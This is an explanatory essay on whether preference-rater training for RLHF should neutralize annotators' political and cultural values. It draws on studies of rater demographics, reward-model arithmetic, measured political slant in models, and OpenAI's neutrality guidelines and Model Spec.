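# Should Rater Training Neutralize Annotators' Political and Cultural Values?

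## What preference raters do and why their values matter

Preference raters are paid to compare a language model's answers and record which one is better. Companies use those records to train their models, so the raters' judgments help shape what chatbots tell users. Some of the questions are political or moral, and raters have their own political and moral views. Some developers therefore instruct raters not to let their own political or cultural values decide their ratings (a neutrality instruction).

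Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their country should admit more refugees, and a rater has to choose between two answers. Answer A begins with people fleeing persecution and what admission does for them, then turns to housing, schools and the public budget. Answer B begins with those costs and with what a government owes the people who already live there, then turns to the refugees' situation. Both are accurate, clearly written and about the same length, and both leave the conclusion to the user. They differ in what comes first and how much room it gets.

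The obvious standards for a "better" answer don't settle the choice between A and B. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and both A and B would pass. Raters must then judge which considerations deserve prominence, and without a rule for that, they will tend to rely on what seems important to them. A rater who thinks rich countries take in too few refugees will probably find A more relevant, and one who thinks they take in too many will probably find B more relevant, so both could honestly report that they had chosen the more relevant answer.

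Items like this are a minority of the work. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors tagged 7.7% of the prompts used in their training comparisons as requests for opinionated content, and 1.1% as requests for moral judgment. But those prompts came from early customers of a developer tool, and the public may well ask chatbots a different mix of questions today.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Before raters are involved, developers pre-train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that a model picks up biases from that text along with grammar and facts. Raters are therefore only one possible source of slant, meaning a systematic tendency to favour one side of contested questions, and even perfectly impartial raters would not guarantee an impartial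 model.

Raters come in at the next phase, fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues described the version that became the template:

1. Raters write model answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in this case), and the language model trains on them by imitation.
2. Raters rank several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine at a time, over about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking breaks down into 6 to 36 pairs. These records of which answer a rater judged better are the preference data.
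3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It learns to give any answer a score, by a formula that pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's.
4. The language model writes answers to further prompts (about 31,000), the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

In that last stage, the reward model scores the answers in place of the raters, often on questions they never saw. It has learned only from their choices. If a rater picks A on the refugee item, the ranking doesn't show whether the rater preferred A's prose or its politics. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so there was usually no second judgment to offset the first.

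The effect on behaviour is large. Raters preferred answers from a model fine-tuned in this way to those from GPT-3, which had only been pre-trained, even though GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned).

Developers have since varied the process. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical study of what raters are for, Coyne (2026) notes that some methods train directly on the comparisons without a reward model, and that others have a language model do the ranking, which costs much less. Developers still use human raters, however. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

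### Who the raters are

The best-documented group of raters is small and not recent. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American; roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. These figures are rough, since each respondent counts for about five percentage points. The published results include nothing on politics or religion, the information most needed here. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that their contractors' beliefs, cultural backgrounds and personal histories might affect value judgments, and that the group was clearly unrepresentative of the people who would use the models. For GPT-4 and OpenAI's later work, *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how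 developers collect such data, found no further information about the raters.

Most of what is known about the current workforce comes from leaks and surveys. According to documents that Cox obtained for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), more than ten thousand contractors work on some OpenAI projects. Two of the contractors he interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people for AI training. On Project Lily, a contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian article that draws on the same reporting, adds that the rater compares four replies, scores each from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the choice in writing.

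Raters' values can enter this routine before they score anything. The rater has to guess whether the person asking about refugees wants a briefing, a recommendation, or help thinking the matter through, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater's guess may differ from what the user meant. A supervisor can check the rater's written defence, but a rater of any politics could write "A answers the question more directly" about the answer they happened to agree with.

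Pay and conditions vary widely. Punto Informatico reports pay of over $50 an hour for one Project Lily worker in North America. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The workers' median pay was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union has an interest in the result, and the sample includes people who do other data work, such as rating search results, so the 87% doesn't describe preference raters specifically. Still, a hurried rater with little training seems more likely to rely on first reactions, and on the refugee item a first reaction is likely to be partly political.

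### How raters learn the job

Rater training starts from guidelines, which are written rules for judging which answer is better. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, these instructions are typically comprehensive and include advice on edge cases. They usually come with worked examples. For an early OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues explained the task to Scale AI's workers with instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves. They also warned that such comparisons have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two texts are similar.

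Raters then get feedback. Ouyang and colleagues ran an onboarding process and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. A year later, OpenAI described weekly meetings with its reviewers. Cox found that on the newer and much larger projects, some contractors review the work of others, partly to catch colleagues who have let an AI do the rating.

Companies also test how often raters agree with each other and with the company's own staff. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates by comparing the candidates' labels with the researchers' labels. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, which explicitly included political text, and rank answers by quality. The rough cutoff was 75% agreement with the researchers, and the raters who passed later agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

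Agreement of 73% is well above the 50% expected if two people chose between two answers at random, but a long way from consensus. It is also about the rate at which experts agree with each other. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers comparing summaries of texts, a much less contentious subject than refugee policy, agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% where the researchers had discussed the comparisons.

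That last number shows that discussion can bring raters into agreement, but not why. They may have pointed out details that others had missed, settled on a shared convention, or deferred to whoever argued best. Raters' values may also still affect their ratings even when agreement is high, because two raters with the same politics will agree on the refugee item without any training.

### Mistakes, biased reasoning and values

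Training of this kind can correct several different things in a rater, and the dispute concerns only one of them.

A rater may be mistaken about facts. Suppose a rater marks answer A down for misstating how many refugees the country admitted last year, but A's figure is right. A trainer can show the rater the official statistics, and the rater should then drop the objection.

A rater may also handle evidence in a biased way without believing anything false. This rater looks up the study behind A's claim that most refugees find work within a few years and discounts it because its sample is small, but accepts an equally small study behind B's claim about costs. The trainer has to correct the rater's method, either by teaching the rater to check both claims equally hard or to imagine that each study had found the opposite and ask whether it would still seem as good or as weak.

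Suppose two raters who have been through all of that still choose different answers. They accept the same figures, have scrutinized both studies equally, and expect the same consequences if the country admits more people. One believes the claims of people in danger outweigh moderate burdens on people who are safe, so an answer to this question should begin with the danger. The other believes a government is responsible first to its own residents, so the answer should begin with them. The trainer can't resolve this disagreement by correcting their facts or methods, because the raters differ only in their values, meaning what they think matters and how much.

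Coyne draws a similar distinction between kinds of questions. Some have answers that are true or false whatever anyone thinks, such as whether a medication dose is correct. Others depend on what a community believes, such as whether a phrase is offensive. On a third kind, reasonable people continue to disagree, and no independent standard can settle the matter. The refugee item involves many factual questions, but the choice between A and B comes down to a persistent disagreement over values. It is a contested question in the strict sense, meaning that informed people disagree about it because they hold different values, not only different beliefs about the facts.

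Biased reasoning and values are not perfectly separable. What people care about affects which evidence they look for, so some biased reasoning comes from values, and a trainer who insists that raters scrutinize evidence evenly will sometimes put pressure on both. Someone who believes in moral truths might add that values can be mistaken too. Coyne accepts that the choice of standard is, in effect, a metaethical question, meaning one about the status of moral claims. But a company that trains raters has no agreed reference work for moral truths, so the distinction still matters in practice.

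Some ratings don't reflect any real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the task, and that this is common for the kind of value judgments discussed here. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. One contractor told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. A developer who finds a political lean in a batch of ratings therefore can't assume that it reflects the raters' convictions.

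Hardly anyone objects to correcting raters' factual errors or asking them to scrutinize evidence even-handedly. The open question is whether training should also aim to remove the influence of raters' own values when they judge answers to contested questions.

Whether training should neutralize raters' values is a separate question from whether the model should be neutral, though the two are easy to confuse. A company could want a chatbot that takes no side on refugees and still ask raters for their frank opinions, provided it recruited people with a wide range of views and found a sound way to combine their ratings. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project in which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India gave ratings, following instructions to judge by their individual opinion rather than by the more usual external rubric.

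In 2023, OpenAI publicly took the position that raters should apply a common standard that favours no political group, and that any lean that remains is a defect to fix. The opposing position is that raters' differing values on contested questions are part of what a developer needs to learn, so training should leave those values in place and the developer should deal openly with the disagreement.

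## How a rater's values reach a model

The benefit of training raters to be neutral depends on how much of a model's slant comes from them and how the rest of the training process changes that slant. In theory, a model can come to almost always favor a view that only a modest majority of its raters hold. Measurements of real raters and models are more mixed, and some suggest that slant also comes from sources raters don't control.

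### From a majority of raters to a habit of the model

Reward models usually rely on a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, which also serves to rank players from the results of their matches. It gives each answer a score and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If 70% of raters prefer answer A on the refugee item, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because that gap gives a predicted chance of 70%.

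The language model then trains to earn high scores, but developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, since a model that chased scores without limit could end up writing strange text that happens to score well. The penalty weight sets how strict they are. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the solution to this trade-off. The ideal trained model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by the exponential of the answer's score divided by the penalty weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When we compare only two answers, the rescaling cancels out:

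new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((score of A − score of B) / penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, for example, the gap of 0.85 becomes about 8.5, and the odds of A rise about 4,780-fold. A model that used to write A and B equally often would now write A more than 99.9% of the time, even though three in ten raters preferred B.

Now suppose that rater training narrows the split to 55/45. The gap falls to 0.20, and the odds of A rise about 7.4-fold. This is a far smaller change, but a model that started at 50% would still write A 88% of the time. To keep the rise below twofold, the split would have to be closer to even than about 51.7/48.3. Neutrality training that works fairly well could therefore still leave the model with a visible lean.

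The exaggeration comes from the penalty weight. With a weight of 1, a model that started out evenly split would reproduce the raters' 70/30 split exactly. Smaller weights exaggerate the majority and larger ones understate it. The same solution underlies direct preference optimization, one of the methods that skip the reward model, so skipping that model doesn't in principle remove the effect.

Real training departs from this calculation, which assumes that A and B differ only in emphasis, that the reward model reproduces the 70/30 split exactly, and that training continues to the optimum. When each comparison has a single judge, as most did for Ouyang and colleagues, the reward model is trained on many loosely similar items instead of 100 votes on one, so it has to estimate the split from the overall tendency across them. A developer may also stop training well before the optimum. The figure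 of 4,780 shows the direction in which the process pushes and how hard it can push, but it is not a forecast.

The formula also assumes that a single scale of quality lies behind everyone's choices. When seventy of a hundred raters choose A over B, it assigns the same gap whether all hundred were torn but leaned slightly toward A, or seventy firmly favoured A and thirty firmly favoured B. In the second case, the thirty may have made no mistake about the facts or the instructions, but training still treats their votes as noise around the majority's ranking.

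### Whether raters' politics predict their ratings

None of this shows that politics produces 70/30 splits. The most direct evidence comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot replies to prompts about gender for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness, sensitivity and stereotypical bias. The replies came from a model without safety training, sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, so many were cruder than what a commercial chatbot would produce.

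After adjusting for gender, age, ethnicity and country, Ali and colleagues found that politics predicted two of the five ratings. Conservatives rated replies about 28% higher than liberals did for sensitivity and 27% higher for emotional awareness, though in regressions of this kind such percentages normally describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not points on the scale. Politics had no detectable effect on ratings of toxicity, stereotypical bias or helpfulness. The helpfulness result matters most here because helpfulness is the closest of the five qualities to what preference raters usually judge.

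Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven models on either liberals' or conservatives' ratings, using equal numbers of each. The copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Another language model did the scoring, and its judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time. Toxicity didn't differ significantly. Raters' politics can therefore affect a model, but in this experiment the effect was small, and at least one technical choice seems to have mattered as much. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 relative to an untuned model, while training on only the majority rating for each reply reduced it by 0.158.

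A rater's politics also do little to predict how that rater will judge a particular reply. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each political group, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, so most of the disagreement about toxicity would remain even if every rater had the same politics.

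Research on other rating tasks also finds group differences that are real but limited:

- *Offensiveness.* *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports ratings of online comments by 262 people. Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than the reference group, and Hispanic raters 0.41 points lower, where the reference group's predicted score was about 2. Women's scores didn't differ significantly from the reference group's.
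- *Nationality.* In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), American raters agreed with one another more than they agreed with Indian raters. This bears on cultural values, which a company may overlook if it thinks of slant only as left against right.
- *Toxicity.* *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes attempts to predict raters' scores from one fact about them at a time. Predictions from race were off by 0.88 points on average, and those from gender, age or education by 0.98 to 1.0. The most useful single fact was whether the rater thought toxic comments were a problem online.

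The toxicity result suggests that demographic categories are poor proxies for values. Two people of the same age, race and education can disagree about whether rude comments matter, and that disagreement affects their ratings more directly than their demographics do. A company that checks only its raters' demographics could miss much of the influence their values have on the ratings.

Asking raters to judge on behalf of the public may not remove the influence of their own values. In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), people judged whether pairs of sentences raised a fairness problem and also guessed what the average American would say. Their demographics, including political stance, had a clearer effect on the guesses than on their own judgments, apparently because people differ in whom they picture as average.

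*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found much less variation. Its 550 raters chose the preferable of two actions in a range of scenarios, and each recorded demographic group favoured the traits under study at about the same rate. That is some reason to doubt that background affects every judgment, but groups with the same average can still disagree about individual scenarios if those disagreements cancel out.

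The refugee item could produce larger differences than most of these tasks. Raters of any politics can see when a reply is rude or incoherent, but Answers A and B are neither, so a rater has to choose between them mostly by priorities. None of the experiments above used pairs matched that closely.

### What early opinion tests showed

Researchers can also examine a finished model to see whose opinions its answers resemble. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) did this with OpinionQA, a test built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center surveys. The study compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 US demographic groups. Those models are several generations old, but people still cite the results as evidence that human feedback moves models to the left.

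For each question, Santurkar and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of people who chose each one. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least shifting needed to turn one set of shares into the other, with each shift weighted by how far it moves along the scale. They then converted this distance into a similarity score from 0 to 1. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away out of a possible three and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

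The table gives the scores for an OpenAI model with only pre-training and for a later one that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback.

| Group | davinci (pre-trained only) | text-davinci-003 (tuned on feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

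The pre-trained model was about equally close to liberals and to the very conservative. The tuned model was clearly closer to liberals, and the order of the income groups had reversed. Santurkar and colleagues found a similar shift toward people with more education. But the tuned model had moved away from every group in the table, though least from liberals and the wealthy. Its similarity to liberals fell from 0.774 to 0.721, so it moved toward them only relative to other groups.

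The tuned model was further from everyone because it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas real groups are divided. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers roughly matched the most common ones among liberals and moderates, and they call the result close to a caricature, with 99% approval of Joe Biden. This is consistent with the Bradley-Terry arithmetic, which turns majorities into near-certainties. It doesn't prove that raters' votes were the cause, because other parts of the tuning could also have made the model more certain.

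The evidence about the raters themselves is limited and correlational. Santurkar and colleagues observed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models matched the demographics of Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, who were mostly young and university-educated. They warned that this couldn't establish a link, because OpenAI had not published who rated for its production models. The match also doesn't extend to politics, since there are no published figures for the contractors' political views, and the models' similarity to wealthy Americans is weak evidence of the views of a mostly non-American group. Santurkar and colleagues also noted that almost none of the contractors were over 65 and that the models represented older people badly. But the models with only pre-training represented them badly too, so a shortage of older raters can't be the whole explanation.

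AI21's tuned model behaved much more like the models that had only been pre-trained, so tuning on human feedback doesn't seem to produce the same shift in every model.

### Before or after pre-training

Two recent studies seem to disagree about the stage at which slant enters a model. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, trace geopolitical bias to post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found political leanings in most models that had only been pre-trained.

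For seven models from seven companies, Bladon and Bent compared the base version, which has had only pre-training, with the chat version. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and the order of the names, and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first name wouldn't be mistaken for a political preference.

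The results are in log-odds, where 0 means no preference and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour. On favouring China, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and the chat version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1. The American and French models became less favourable to China after post-training. In six of the seven families, the shift was in the direction one would guess from the developer's home country, a pattern that chance would produce about one time in eight.

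Qwen is the only one of the seven chat models that ended up clearly pro-China, scoring +2.91 when it answered with a single letter. When Bladon and Bent had it explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering, its score fell to +0.84 and its choices were almost even. Chatbots usually give users explanations rather than single letters, so +2.91 probably overstates how pro-China Qwen would seem to them.

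The larger problem is the title, because the results support "it's the post-training" much better than "it's the humans" and show nothing specific about raters. Turning a base version into a chat version involves raters' comparisons, the guidelines behind them, example answers from staff or other models, safety training, and the company's choice of what data to keep. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell which of these mattered, or whether a company intended the result. They also can't rule out that post-training merely makes an existing preference easier to measure.

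To isolate the effect of raters, researchers would have to keep the base model, prompts and guidelines the same and change only who does the rating. Ali and colleagues came close to that design when they compared liberal and conservative ratings. They found a difference of about five percentage points, but they studied a different subject and used smaller models than the leading chatbots.

Ceron and colleagues used language models to classify samples of documents from the training data of three publicly available model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Most documents had no political leaning, but among those that did, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio ranged from 1.7 to 2.6 in the pre-training data. In OLMo 3's post-training data, it was 6.3 for the example answers and 4.5 for the preference comparisons.

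They also asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from European voting guides, and grouped the answers into eight issues such as migration and social welfare. The base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way on these issues as the later versions. Across all pairs of models and datasets, the models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training data, averaging 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

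That correlation is less informative than it looks, because the positions in the pre-training datasets were so similar (their average correlation with one another was 0.96) that a model might well match a dataset it had never trained on almost as closely as its own. Pythia's result wasn't statistically significant, and only OLMo 3 came with data from every stage. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that changing the data would change the model.

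The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different questions, such as whether childcare should be free and whether China acted justifiably in an invented border incident. A model could pick up its views on childcare from the web and its views on China from post-training. Both projects have trouble measuring the preferences of base models, which often don't answer questions in a usable form, so a weak preference may reflect a bad measurement. Post-training could also strengthen a political lean, since Ceron and colleagues found that political content was scarcer but more one-sided in OLMo 3's post-training data than in its pretraining data.

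Pre-training can also influence how a model learns from its raters. Developers normally build the reward model out of a language model, and Christian and colleagues tested whether the starting model matters. They trained reward models on identical preference data, some from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma, and then used them to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. In earlier work on two reward models from one developer, the top answers were variants of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

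More preference data narrowed the difference. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring Llama and Gemma close together, and that wasn't enough when they started from Qwen. The differences were over single words, and a preference for "Freedom" doesn't show how a reward model would score answers about refugees. Still, the same ratings produced different scores, so a developer can't assume that a reward model will pass on its raters' judgments unchanged.

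### How much neutral raters could achieve

Neutral raters would help most if a model's slant comes from the raters' own values. In the ideal calculation, narrowing the split among raters even partly greatly reduces the model's lean. But the effects of raters' politics measured so far are modest. If they are equally modest in commercial training, a company that neutralized its raters perfectly might see little change in its model.

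If the slant comes from the guidelines, better rater training could make it worse. Under guidelines that put humanitarian considerations first, disciplined raters would choose answer A every time, whatever their politics, while undisciplined raters would sometimes depart from the rule.

Raters also have little control over example answers and other tuning data. If a company trains its model on thousands of answers with the same emphasis, written by staff or another model, neutral comparisons can offset that emphasis only where raters have a reason to prefer something else.

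The same condition applies to slant from pre-training, and the result depends on how neutral raters choose. Suppose a base model answers the refugee question with a one-sided case for admission 60% of the time, and with a one-sided case against it and a balanced answer 20% of the time each. If neutrality means only that raters don't favour either side, and they therefore choose evenly among the three kinds of answer, each kind gets the same score. Training then doesn't change the model's slant, and it still argues for admission three times as often as against it.

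Suppose instead that raters mark down one-sidedness in either direction and prefer the balanced answer to each of the others 70% of the time. With the same penalty weight of 0.1, the model would give the balanced answer about 99.9% of the time. The one-sided answers would still favour admission by three to one, but users would rarely see them. So raters could in principle correct a slant they did not create, as long as the reward model learns their preference accurately.

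People seem to object to one-sided answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study of how people rate political answers from AI systems, participants criticized answers for arguing only one side and rarely disliked balanced ones. Some complained that the balanced answers were unclear or treated unequal positions as equal.

Marking down one-sidedness would have less effect on the original pair of answers, because neither A nor B is one-sided. If neutral raters then split evenly between them, the model will keep opening with whichever consideration its earlier training put first.

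## What a neutrality instruction asks a rater to do

Neutral raters might split evenly or reward balance, depending on what they take neutrality to mean. A company that tells raters to "set your views aside" hasn't told them what to use instead. They could reasonably take the instruction to mean any of five tasks, which can lead to different ratings of the same answers.

### Five tasks under one instruction

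Suppose a rater who favours admitting more refugees gets the refugee item. At first, the rater prefers answer A, which begins with people fleeing persecution, to answer B, which begins with costs and duties to residents.

| Task | Question the rater has to answer | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| Don't reward agreement | Would I still choose A if I held the opposite view? | Tie |
| Apply a written rule | Which answer fits the guidelines better? | B, if the guidelines say to begin with effects on the user's country |
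| Predict other people's judgment | Which answer would most people here prefer? | B, if the rater thinks most people there put residents first |
| Judge only procedure | Which answer is more accurate, balanced and civil? | Tie |
| Skip the item | Does my choice depend on my values? | No rating |

A rater who is only trying not to reward agreement can still prefer a response for any reason that would hold if the rater's opinion were different. If A explained asylum law more clearly, the rater could still choose it. But A's only advantage here is that it opens with what the rater cares about, so the rater has no legitimate reason to prefer it. If the rating form doesn't allow ties, the rater will have to decide based on something trivial, such as a smoother first sentence.

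A written rule can supply the missing reason, but then the rating depends on the rule. If the rule were that a response should begin with the people the decision affects most, the same rater would probably choose A, even though they had set their own views aside just as completely. If the guidelines don't mention order or emphasis, the rater still lacks a reason to choose.

To predict other people's judgment, a rater must know which people to consider, and the predictions can exaggerate a majority. Suppose 60% of the public would prefer B, and nine in ten raters correctly guess that B is the majority's choice. If each rater records the answer they think most people prefer, the data will show a 90/10 split. The best-fitting gap between the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula is then 2.20, instead of the 0.41 that a 60/40 split would give, so the reward model learns a near-consensus that doesn't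 exist. Asking each rater to estimate the percentage who would prefer B would avoid this. Coyne similarly recommends that developers who want to learn a community's preferences give the reward model percentages instead of a yes or no.

Judging only procedure also produces a tie between A and B, but the result can differ when one answer is one-sided. Suppose answer C argues only for admission, with more detail and better evidence than A. A rater guarding against their own agreement asks whether they would reward an equally detailed case against admission. If so, they can choose C. A rater judging balance chooses A. So the choice between these two tasks could determine whether raters correct a one-sided habit the model learned in pre-training.

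A skip can look much like a tie but affects training differently. If the developer counts a tie as half a vote for each answer, training pulls the two scores together. A skipped item has no such effect, so the scores depend on what the reward model has learned from other comparisons. Skipping also changes who does the rating, because raters who notice that their values are involved drop out and leave the item to those who don't notice.

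The wording of a question can make clear which of these tasks raters should do. Coyne offers "Which best fits company policy?" as a question that reminds raters of their limited authority, and answering it clearly means applying a rule. Raters who are asked whether most people would find an answer offensive have to make a prediction, and those who are asked whether it is true, given what they know, have to judge its accuracy. But if raters are asked only whether something is offensive, the question fits several of the tasks.

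Coyne uses the term "fragmentation" for the result of such vagueness. Some raters try to follow the designers' preferences, others an independent standard, and others their own judgment, and the developer trains on the mixture. If five raters performed the five tasks in the table, the developer could receive two ties, two votes for B and a blank. The developer could easily mistake the raters' different interpretations of their job for disagreement about refugees.

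### What developers told raters in 2022

In a passage that Coyne quotes, Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "We are aligning to our preferences," meaning the preferences of the researchers and, by proxy, of OpenAI. They didn't describe their goal as neutrality. The rest of the set-up, including the 75% cutoff for agreement with the researchers, fits the goal they stated.

Coyne calls this the extension model, because raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under this model, raters set aside their own views and adopt the designers'. On the refugee item, they would have to work out whether OpenAI's researchers would prefer A or B. They couldn't work this out from the general instruction to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, which Coyne uses to illustrate fragmentation.

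Anthropic did nearly the opposite that year. Its researchers, also quoted by Coyne, said they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They chose workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. They didn't filter workers by agreement, although they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

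A rater working for Anthropic could therefore have chosen A because it seemed more helpful to them, without breaking any instruction. But Anthropic discussed hard cases with the raters in a shared chat channel, which Coyne thinks mixed the company's judgments into theirs.

According to Coyne, a DeepMind team asked raters narrower questions about whether an answer had broken specific rules, such as a rule against threatening statements or one against financial advice. A rater's politics are less likely to affect the answers to such questions, but the answers also decide fewer comparisons. Neither A nor B threatens anyone, so a rater could apply the rule against threats perfectly and still have no reason to prefer one of them.

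### OpenAI's "culture war" rules

The best-known neutrality instruction comes from *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, which OpenAI released in February 2023, apparently in response to conservative complaints that ChatGPT had a liberal bias. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reports that the guidelines dated from July 2022 and that OpenAI updated them that December, after ChatGPT's launch. In the accompanying post, OpenAI said the guidelines were explicit that reviewers "should not favor any political group". It also gave "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of its more general guidance.

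One section deals with "culture war" topics. Kopytoff lists abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights among them, along with cultural conflicts over "values, morality, and lifestyle". The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduces the advice, which comes to this:

- When a user asks about a controversial topic, the chatbot should offer to describe the viewpoints of some people and movements.
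- It should break complex, politically loaded questions into simpler informational ones where possible.
- If a user asks for an argument for some position, it should generally write one, unless the request is inflammatory or dangerous.
- It shouldn't affiliate with one side, such as a political party, or judge a group to be good or bad.

These rules describe how the chatbot should behave and don't cover how raters should notice or handle their own views. A rater would be applying a written rule that is largely procedural. A and B both describe more than one viewpoint, take no side and condemn no group, so the rules give no reason to prefer one over the other. Both rank above C, which argues only for admission. An answer that split the question into informational parts, such as how many people apply for asylum and what housing them costs, might do better than any of the three.

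A rater could misapply neutrality when judging requested arguments. OpenAI's example for this rule was a request for an argument for using more fossil fuels, and it said the chatbot should provide the argument "without qualifiers". Suppose a user asks for an argument for admitting fewer refugees, and the rater has to choose between an unqualified argument and a balanced overview. By OpenAI's standard, the unqualified argument is better. Neutrality in this case means that people on each side can get their argument written. A rater who equates neutrality with balance would choose the overview, and a rater who dislikes the argument might do the same.

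Raters still have to use judgment to apply this rule in borderline cases. OpenAI defined inflammatory or dangerous requests as those promoting ideas, actions or crimes that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery or terrorist attacks. Some raters might think that an argument for turning away every refugee meets that definition, because people sent back have died in the past. Others would consider it an ordinary position on immigration. Both groups are supposed to apply the same test, but their views on refugees could easily lead them to apply it differently.

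### From rules for raters to rules for the model

OpenAI has since published much longer rules, and their main audience has changed. The first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), which describes how its models should behave, drew partly on documentation OpenAI had already used for training on human feedback. OpenAI intended researchers and data labelers to use the draft as guidelines, but was also working on ways for models to learn from it directly. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the draft's default behaviours included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

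The headings changed in later versions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the second version's rule about objectivity alongside "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". The April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that OpenAI was training its models to follow the document's principles, but that the models in use didn't yet fully do so. The main body of the October edition (2025) consists of direct instructions to the model.

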